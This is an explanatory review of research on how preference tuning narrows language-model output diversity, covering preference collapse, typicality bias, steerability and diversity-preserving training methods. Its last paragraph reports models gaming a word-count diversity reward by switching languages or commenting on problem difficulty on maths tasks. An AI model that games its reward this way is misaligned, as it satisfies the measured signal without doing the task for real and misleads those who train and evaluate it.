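Typicality bias is a preference that raters share, but preference tuning can also narrow answers when raters disagree. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which combines all the raters' judgements. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap between their scores is ln 4, or 1.39. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the best model then gives A a probability proportional to π_ref(A) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

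The table shows how often the best model would choose A over B if the reference model found them equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If so, favouring the majority helps, just as a vote among several careless raters is more reliable than one rater's opinion. But if 60% of people like one kind of joke and 40% like another, the 40% will almost never get the kind they like. The reward model can't distinguish these situations, because raters who are all nearly indifferent can produce the same 60–40 split as two groups that disagree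 strongly.

Combining raters' preferences can also favour an answer that few people like best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count when the data leave out something that affects judgements, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count depends on how often it beats the alternatives on average, so an answer that is many people's second choice can win.

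Suppose raters compare a dark joke, an absurd joke and a mild pun. Forty per cent like the dark joke best, then the pun, then the absurd joke. Another 40% have the opposite order. The remaining 20% like the pun best and divide equally on the other two. The pun beats each of the other jokes in 60% of comparisons, so its reward is 0.41 higher. At β = 0.05, a model that started with all three equally likely would end up telling the pun more than 99.9% of the time, although only a fifth of raters like it best. This invented example shows how a reward model can favour a safe, conventional answer even if no individual rater has a bias towards familiar text.

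### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model ignores minority preferences almost completely. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training maximises reward with no KL penalty, the model will always give that answer. Adding the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it pulls the model towards the reference model's preferences rather than the raters'.

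This happens even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Suppose someone asks for a drink, the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, and 60% of raters prefer tea. At β = 1, the tuned model's probability of suggesting each drink is proportional to the reference probability times the share of raters who prefer that drink, which is 0.9 × 0.4 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.6 for tea. The tuned model therefore still suggests coffee 86% of the time. It matches the raters' 60–40 split only if β = 1 and the reference model is evenly divided. Stopping training early can reduce the mismatch but, as Xiao and colleagues note, can't remove it, because the target itself is skewed.

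At β = 0.05, the result reverses and the model suggests tea 99.7% of the time. The model gives the raters' favourite when the penalty is weak but keeps to the reference model's most likely answer when it is strong. Neither setting reliably selects the familiar answer unless the raters also prefer it, so the explanation depends heavily on typicality bias.

Xiao and colleagues found evidence that the extreme case occurs in practice. They drew pairs of answers from reference versions of Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, since every extra token makes a text less probable. But extreme odds between two exact texts don't imply extreme odds between two opinions, because a model can word the same opinion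 in a huge number of ways, and the opinion's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings.

### Facts that fit badly

The typicality account has trouble explaining why Harrington's models named the octopus as their favourite animal far more often than dogs, which are presumably more familiar. The account could still hold if a base model assigns "octopus" a higher probability when the speaker is an AI assistant. Otherwise, an ordinary difference in reward explains the result better. If raters preferred octopus answers 57% of the time, the reward gap would be about 0.3, and at β = 0.05 this would raise the octopus from 10% of answers to 98%. Testing this would require data on how raters or reward models score the different animals.

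**Training can collapse to one answer even when rewards are equal.** GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both and none for anything else. Under the objective's exact solution, the two numbers should keep their original odds. But across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. Unless the base model was already nearly certain to produce 1, training reduced variety more than the objective required.

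Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. A model in training samples its common answers more often, so it also reinforces them more often. In an idealised version of training, the logarithm of the odds between answers a and b changes at the rate

p_a · A_a − p_b · A_b,

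where p is an answer's current probability and A is its reward minus the model's average reward. Suppose a model produces 1 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.1 and something invalid with probability 0.6. Its average reward is 0.4, so both valid answers have A = 0.6. The rate is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, and 1 pulls ahead of 2 although they earn the same reward. This "rich-get-richer" effect favours familiar answers without any bias in the raters.

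Sinha and colleagues overstate the effect when they argue that it makes collapse inevitable. For tied answers, the drift slows as invalid answers disappear, because A approaches zero. With a KL penalty, π* is the only maximum of the objective, and at π* tied answers have the same relative odds as in the reference model. The result better supports the claim that a model can lose variety on the way to the optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach.

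Kirk and colleagues' experiment with raising the KL penalty is harder to explain. With α = 0.1, the typicality formula predicts that the dog will make up 96% of answers at β = 0.01, 64% at 0.05, 43% at 0.5 and 41% at 1.0, so variety should have increased as they raised β through these values. Instead it fell. Training may not have got close to the best model for each β. Even in the exact solution, variety can fall temporarily as β rises if the reward favours a rare answer, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation, and a β of 1.0 may still be a weak penalty if rewards differ by several points.

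These formulas don't apply to SFT, which has no reward. Yet in many open models, SFT removes more variety than preference tuning does. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that SFT makes stories more predictable. They used the base model of one family to measure how improbable each token was, on average, in stories written by the other family's checkpoints.

| Change in surprise per token, compared with the base model's stories | After SFT | After DPO |
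|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories became very slightly less predictable at DPO, although they should have become more predictable again if preference tuning mainly rewarded typical text. Each family's own final model did score the DPO stories as more familiar than the SFT stories, which suggests that DPO moved the writing towards the family's own style rather than towards text that any model would score as typical. The test used only ten prompts, and DPO could have rewarded other qualities that made the stories less predictable. Predictability is also different from variety, since a model can write many different stories that are all easy to predict.

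Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but preference tuning normally starts from the SFT model. The solution is then proportional to π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β), which favours answers that are likely under the base model, even if SFT has made others more common. This would fit what happened to "serendipity" in Olmo 3.1. It was the most common random word after SFT, but the base model had never produced it, and its share halved at DPO. If the answers raters find familiar are closer to those the base model makes likely, preference tuning can make an answer that SFT introduced less common.

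## Whether variety is lost or moved into longer and better answers

A chat model's answers to the same question are more alike than its base model's. Users lose nothing if the missing answers were bad, or if one long answer now contains what several short ones used to. The comparison of correct and incorrect answers from Olmo 3 tested the first possibility on tasks that software can check, but open-ended questions need other tests.

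### One long answer in place of several short ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base model Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta tuned with RLHF. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed matters, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

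| | Helpfulness | Average length | Similarity between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions, base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| Disputed questions, chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended questions, base | 3.08 | 149 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended questions, chat | 4.94 | 552 | 0.34 |

The similarity score is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Long answers on the same subject tend to share more words than short ones, so part of the rise in similarity may come from length alone.

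GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its five answers to a question fell into the same category much more often than the base model's did.

Lake and colleagues describe this change with two terms from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if different views appear in different answers. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.) Per-prompt diversity measures how much answers to the same prompt differ, so a model that gives everybody the same balanced survey scores as low as one that gives everybody the same one-sided opinion.

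The researchers tested whether the chat answers left out anything useful. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat answer already contained and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of new material tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly covered the same material as the chat answer. The researchers concluded that tuning had removed little useful information.

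The test somewhat favors the chat model. It used a temperature of 0.5, which makes a base model's rare answers even rarer. Five samples would also miss an idea that appears in one of every fifty answers about 90% of the time. A judge of helpfulness may mark down an answer for being short, even if its one sentence contains a good and unusual idea. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

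Lake and colleagues also tested whether tuning had added anything by trying to get the chat model's answers from the base model with prompts alone. Their prompts included example answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the best of the base model's five attempts was about as similar to the chat model's answer (0.33) as the chat model's answers were to each other (0.34). Because the summary contained much of the content, the result is better evidence that a base model can write like an assistant than that it would have chosen the same points on its own.

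Overton pluralism can't make up for lost variety when a question calls for a single choice. A model asked "What is your favourite animal?" would be avoiding the question if it replied with a survey of popular animals. If it names the octopus every time, the dog and the horse never appear in its answers. The same is true of a poem, a story, a joke or a random number, because the model can't include the alternatives as it could in a list of ideas. More than half of the queries in Infinity-Chat asked for creative content of this kind.

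### Counting only the answers that are good enough

A model that writes gibberish does well on most measures of variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count an answer only if it meets a standard of quality. They call the result effective semantic diversity. For a prompt that a model answers K times with programs, it is

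(number of valid programs that behave differently) / K.

Each of the 108 prompts was a competition problem with the goal removed, leaving only a description of the input, an example and an empty function. Models could write any program that accepted the input, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input and always returned something. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test, even if their code differed.

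Suppose 8 of one model's 32 programs work, and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If 28 of another model's 32 programs work but they do only 12 different things, its score is 12/32, or 0.375. The second model offers more to choose from, even though many of its working programs do the same thing.

In an experiment by Shypula and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning wrote code that was less varied in wording and structure than code from SFT models in the same family, but far more of it worked. Across all programs, the reinforcement learning models scored 2.49 standard deviations higher than the SFT models on variety of behavior. Among valid programs only, measured by how often two of them behaved differently, they scored 3.12 standard deviations lower, so the whole gain came from having more programs that ran. DPO's advantage over SFT was only 0.39 standard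 deviations, which could be chance.

The standard for programs is low. One that adds up its inputs and one that averages them count as two different ideas, and neither has to be of use to anyone. Stories required a judge instead. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of stories written for 100 prompts, and how similar pairs of them were in concept and theme. The score for a pair of stories a and b is

quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b)).

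According to the paper's statistical tests, preference-tuned models beat SFT models on stories too, by 1.54 standard deviations. The scores in its appendix, which are averaged over the three prompt formats on a scale from 0 to 100, don't show this advantage. The tuned models are Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, which are built on Llama base models.

| Base model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
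| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

SFT brought a large improvement over the base model each time, but only the smallest model gained anything further from preference tuning. In the largest Tülu 3 model, average quality rose from 62 after SFT to 91 at the end of training, while the average difference between stories fell from 55 to 26. The two changes roughly cancelled out because the formula multiplies by the quality of both stories, which counts quality twice. If it counted quality once, the SFT model would be clearly ahead of the final model, at about 34 to 24.

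Meta's own chat models scored lower than their base models on this measure. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B averaged 7.5 against the base model's 15.3, and the 8B chat version averaged 4.0 against 9.3. The evidence that tuning produces more good and different stories therefore holds only for some tuning recipes, and most of it concerns SFT. The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger for programs than for stories.

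### Random numbers and simple games

For some tasks, a good answer has to be hard to predict. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on three such tasks. They compared the base model with Meta's chat version and with Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models' answers were fairly even. Every tuned model strongly favored 7, and Meta's chat models gave it most of the time. Among the tuned models, the SFT models' answers were the most even, though much less even than the base models'. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have enlarged an existing preference.

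Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. West and Potts raised it for each of the tuned 8B models until the next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's. Their numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. janus had the same difficulty with text-davinci-002 in 2022.

When asked for ten numbers at once, the 70B Tülu models used the eleven possible numbers slightly more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. The tuned models' sequences most often had no repeats, while the base models' sequences most often had three, as truly random sequences of ten do. Only about one in 650 random sequences has no repeats. People also avoid repeats too much when they try to invent random sequences.

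This can matter in games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours one move will lose to anyone who notices. The models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the probability of their next move and chose the best reply. In a hiding game, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player who chose at random would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71 in the hiding game.

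| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, final | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's chat model | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base models ranked first every time, though none played as well as a random player. SFT worsened play only slightly in rock-paper-scissors but a lot in hide and seek. DPO then made the models easier to predict in both games, although it had hardly changed the variety of the 8B model's one-word answers in Parikh's census. Tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while base models showed no consistent pattern.

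No human opponent could read a model's probabilities, so these scores describe the worst case. A model that can run code can also call a random-number generator. West and Potts add that poor play could even be good for safety, because mixed strategies mostly help in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

The third task was to write a four-line poem about an everyday subject. West and Potts held contests on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, each with five poems from the 70B base model, five from Meta's chat model and five from the final Tülu 3. People recruited online saw two poems at a time and judged, in separate comparisons, which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each contest used 60 comparisons per question to determine the winning poem.

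| Judged on | Contests won by the base model | Contests won by a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 4 |
| Preference | 1 | 3 |

The base model's coffee poem that won for originality began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within". One chat model used the phrase "lifting fog" in all five of its coffee poems and started all five of its sleep poems with "Softly".

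Preference correlated more with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, even though one of them won a contest. If the people who provide preference data have similar tastes, a reward model will learn to favour pleasant poems and get little signal about original ones. Favouring pleasantness differs from typicality bias, because a poem could be pleasant without being predictable, but it would push training in much the same direction.

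Four contests are a small sample, since the base model would win all four about once in 81 tries even if the three models were equally original. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons per question on average. The contests also excluded failed attempts, because the researchers kept sampling until they had enough poems of the right length. A user who asks a base model for a poem may get several outputs that aren't poems first. Under the quality-adjusted measure that Shypula and colleagues use, such failures would count against the base model.

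### Simulated people

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. This requires simulated people to differ from one another, which isn't the same as variety in a model's answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for these differences in five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had been through RLHF or a version that uses AI feedback, and the other had not.

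In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. In an earlier human experiment, most people gave similar colours for a word both times but differed more from each other, which suggests real differences between individuals. If everyone had the same associations and merely wavered between them, one person's two answers would differ as much as two people's answers do.

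The score for a word is therefore the average, over people, of

|difference between a person's own two colours − difference from other people's colours| / √2.

People scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored much lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 points, or 3% of the human average, so it can account for only a small part of the gap.

The second task asked which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a simulated population had more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, although a few without preference tuning reached the human level. Preference tuning lowered the probability by 0.08 on average, though the Gemma pair was an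 exception. The models also did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues suspect this is because developers take particular care with political subjects.

These results provide little evidence about base models, because Llama 2 was the only one tested and it gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both tasks. Most of the other models without preference tuning had been instruction-tuned, which may already have removed much of the difference between simulated people.

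The researchers tried to simulate different individuals with personas, each with a race, gender, age, job and home town. They also tried raising the temperature and putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. The irrelevant text helped more than the personas, but no method brought the preference-tuned models close to people on colours. Raising the temperature is an odd remedy because, without personas, the 150 simulated people are one model answering 150 times, with no individual differences to bring out.

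### Taking the other side when asked

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from steerability. Default collapse means that a model nearly always expresses one perspective when nobody has asked for a particular one. Steerability is the model's ability to take a stated perspective when a user tells it to. A model could lose variety in its default answers and still be able to argue for other perspectives when asked.

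Their experiment used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained each copy of a model to favour one end of one value. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

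At test time, the model answered each question with no guidance, and then with instructions to follow each end of the value. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. In a third test, recognition, the model only had to identify which answer matched each end. The figures below are averages for twelve copies of Llama 3.1, two for each value.

| | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows both instructions | Recognises both sides |
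|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT on one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models chose the trained answer almost every time, even when explicitly instructed to do the opposite. On most questions where steering failed, the model could also no longer identify the answer the instructions called for, so these failures look more like confusion than refusal.

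The ability came back quickly, however. The extra training in the last row covered only matching answers with perspectives, not following one, yet afterwards the models followed perspectives more reliably than at the start while mostly keeping their trained default. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt use similar wording, so the models may have partly transferred a skill from one to the other. Still, a little retraining is unlikely to have restored the ability if SFT had erased the model's information about the other side.

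The loss was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the models were told to take the untrained side, their average rating fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 after it. Models that picked the trained option on nearly every two-choice question could therefore still argue for the other one. All the training used two-choice questions, so the models may largely have learned which kind of option to pick.

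DPO showed that a narrow default doesn't have to mean a loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side nearly always, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. With a heavy penalty (β = 2) it could still follow both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but with β = 0.05 this fell below 25%. (The paper reports 1/β.)

RLHF gave less consistent results. On two-choice questions, a lighter penalty led to a stronger default and a faster loss of steerability, as expected. But in free text, the models with heavier penalties ended up harder to steer. The average score for following instructions was 4.3 at β = 0.1, the heavier penalty, and 5.4 at β = 0.001. Kirk and colleagues had also found that a heavier penalty did not preserve variety. However, the judge rejected about 31% of the answers at β = 0.1 as malformed, so this model may simply have been damaged.

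The researchers also trained reward models on raters who disagreed. With the lightest penalty, Llama 3.1 chose the majority's side by default on 93% of questions when raters split 75–25, about the same as when they were unanimous, and on 70% when they split 55–45. The theory of preference tuning predicts this pattern when a single score has to represent everyone, although the narrow majority had a weaker effect than it would at the exact solution.

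A smaller experiment with American political survey questions had a less pronounced result. SFT on the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during the same training, which fits poorly with the idea that models stop following a perspective because they stop recognising it.

None of this training resembles that of a real chat model, which covers many kinds of request and doesn't deliberately teach one side of every question. The researchers also ran each setting only once. The starting models therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary post-training. GPT-4.1 mini had been through all of OpenAI's post-training and was highly steerable on these questions before the experiment began. Ordinary post-training can still reduce steerability somewhat. Dierking and colleagues cite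 Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks. Those tasks include imitating a person from a few examples of their answers, which is harder than following a perspective that the prompt spells out.

### What a user can get back by asking

Users can often get an answer the model doesn't give by default if they know what to ask for. Someone who wants only the case for one side of a dispute can request it, and the balanced answer they would otherwise have received probably already contains that side's main points. Users can also ask for an answer that reflects a particular value or point of view, but if the model has had heavy one-sided training, this may not work until it is retrained.

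Asking for "something else" is less effective because models tend to give the same substitute too, as they did with crows after the octopus. A reader could tell a model to stop writing about lifting fog, but only after seeing enough of its coffee poems to notice the phrase. Prompts designed to draw out variety without naming it may work better than a plain request for another answer.

Randomness is harder to request. The prompt that produced so many sevens already specified a number chosen "uniformly between 0 and 10", and raising the temperature didn't make the tuned models' choices as even as the base model's. Using code to draw the number solves this, and code can also pick one animal from a list. But it can't add an animal that the model left off the list or write the less conventional poem.

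Of the losses in variety, similarity between different users' answers is the hardest for one person to fix. If a thousand people ask for a poem about coffee, each may be happy with the one they get. They would have to compare their poems to find out how similar they are, then make different requests to get more variety. A researcher who simulates a thousand people can compare all the answers, but in experiments by Murthy and colleagues, giving each simulated person a different background did not produce the range of associations that real people have.

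## Prompts and training methods that try to keep both quality and variety

Kirk and colleagues suspected in 2023 that training methods had not yet reached the point where a model can gain quality only by giving up variety. If a newer prompt or training method makes answers more varied without making them worse, the earlier model had not reached that point. A result where variety rises but quality falls is less informative, because another method might increase variety without that loss.

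### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who blame much of the narrowing on raters' preference for familiar text, designed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling to get around it. The user asks a chat model to write five responses to a request and give each one a numerical probability. The user can ask for responses from the full range of possibilities or only for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

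The method relies on a narrow model having a different most likely reply to each kind of request. When someone asks for one joke about coffee, the model will most likely give its usual coffee joke, but when someone asks for five, it will most likely give a list, and the jokes in a list usually differ. So even a model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt could supply five different jokes.

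Raising the temperature, by contrast, keeps the request the same, and a temperature high enough to produce other jokes may also produce nonsense, as janus found with text-davinci-002. With Verbalized Sampling, the model has already written the first joke when it starts the second, so the beginning of a different joke becomes likely at an ordinary temperature. The two methods can also be combined. When Zhang and colleagues generated poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, Verbalized Sampling consistently balanced quality and variety better than ordinary prompts did.

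In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding distance to 1.6–2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One text per request | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, it came from adding the probabilities.

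The embedding scores don't show how much the lists differ from each other. Each score covered 30 texts, in six lists of five. The score would still have been high if all six lists had contained the same five jokes, because only 75 of the 435 possible pairs would have matched. That would be more variety than a single joke, but many users would still get the same five.

Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than in their smaller versions. Two variants, in which the model reasoned first or added more texts over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones.

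A prompt can't restore variety that training has removed, so any variety it brings out must still be in the tuned model. For poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, variety under ordinary prompts, measured by embedding distance, was 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO, compared with 45% for the base model. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% through all the tuned stages. About two thirds of the base model's variety was therefore still available after DPO, although ordinary prompts brought out only a quarter of the base model's variety.

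The extra variety also made the models' output more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on questions from ordinary prompts, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

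When answers are short, such as the names of animals, asking for a long list may work as well as or better than also asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o, while Verbalized Sampling covered 89% and 78%.

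### Choosing rare good answers over common bad ones

Prompts don't change the model, so each user has to know about them. Developers could instead change what the model learns from preference data. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO algorithm and changed only the pairs of answers it trains on. A model generates many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

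An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the other answers, or if a judge model rates it as unusual. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) argues that probability and word counts measure surface features, since a model can express a common idea in rare words.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before further training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training with DivPO produced up to 30% more distinct attributes than before and up to 46% more than training with DPO. But this test used a single prompt for both training and testing, so it doesn't show that a model would become more varied on other requests. On stories, Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO produced 75% more variety than standard methods, with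 similar win rates.

On broader tests, DivPO has mostly slowed the loss of variety. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) used NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that includes creative and subjective requests. The score is the number of meaningfully different answers a model gives when a prompt is repeated.

| Distinct answers per prompt | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
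|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Tuned model | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Tuned model after more DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| Tuned model after DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| Tuned model after ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

After DivPO, all three models were about as varied as before, and Llama was much more varied than after ordinary DPO. DivPO probably didn't increase variety because it selects from the tuned model's own answers. When Samuel and colleagues asked the tuned Qwen model ten times to invent a monster for an underground world, it described a translucent child-spirit every time, so selecting among those answers could not have produced a different kind of monster.

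Samuel and colleagues designed the method in the last row, ReDiPO, to add answers that the base model gives but the tuned model doesn't. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe and low-quality results. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and labels as preferred the one that differs more from its nearest neighbour. Because the scores are close, training on these pairs should have little effect on quality.

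Quality mostly held. Scores on a test of difficult real requests stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the tuned model's for all three models. Losses were limited to single tests, with Qwen's conversation score falling from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10 and the share of IFEval instructions that Llama followed falling from 74% to 68%. The models also complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before. Much of the variety missing from these tuned models was therefore not lost in exchange for quality.

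### Multiplying quality by variety

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. In their method, DARLING, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them are equivalent. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Its reward is

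quality × diversity.

Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below.

Suppose we ask a model six times to name a favourite animal. It says "dog" three times, "cat" once, "octopus" once and, by mistake, "purple" once. The quality scores are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Quality minus average | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Product minus average |
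|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (three times) | 0.9 | +0.20 | 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.02 |
| Cat | 0.8 | +0.10 | 1.0 | 0.80 | +0.28 |
| Octopus | 0.6 | −0.10 | 1.0 | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| Purple | 0.1 | −0.60 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.42 |

If the reward is quality alone, "dog" scores highest and training makes "octopus" rarer. Multiplying quality by diversity puts "cat" first and makes "octopus" more common. "Purple" scores poorly under both rewards because it has almost no quality. Adding quality and diversity gives less protection against such answers. If the reward were quality plus three times diversity, "purple" would score 3.1 and "dog" 2.7.

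The dog remains among the answers because its diversity score rises as it becomes rarer. With large groups and no KL penalty, training would settle when all the remaining answers received the same reward. For these scores, the mix would be about 45% dog, 38% cat and 17% octopus, whereas training on quality alone would end with the dog every time.

Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's chat models on 10,000 prompts from real users. They compared DARLING with GRPO, which rewarded only quality, and with DivPO. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column gives the NoveltyBench count.

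| | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING beat quality-only training on quality and variety at both model sizes, which is strong evidence that models don't have to lose variety to gain quality. The one exception was a set of hard prompts, where the small model's win rate was 31% with DARLING and 34% with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

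DARLING also helped with competition mathematics, where software checks the answers, so a judge's bias toward novelty can't explain the whole gain. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt and 61.0% in 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% after GRPO. A model that keeps trying different approaches during training has more chances to find one that works.

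The result depends on how training measures variety. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual word sequences, the small Llama model gave only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt. On math problems, models learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

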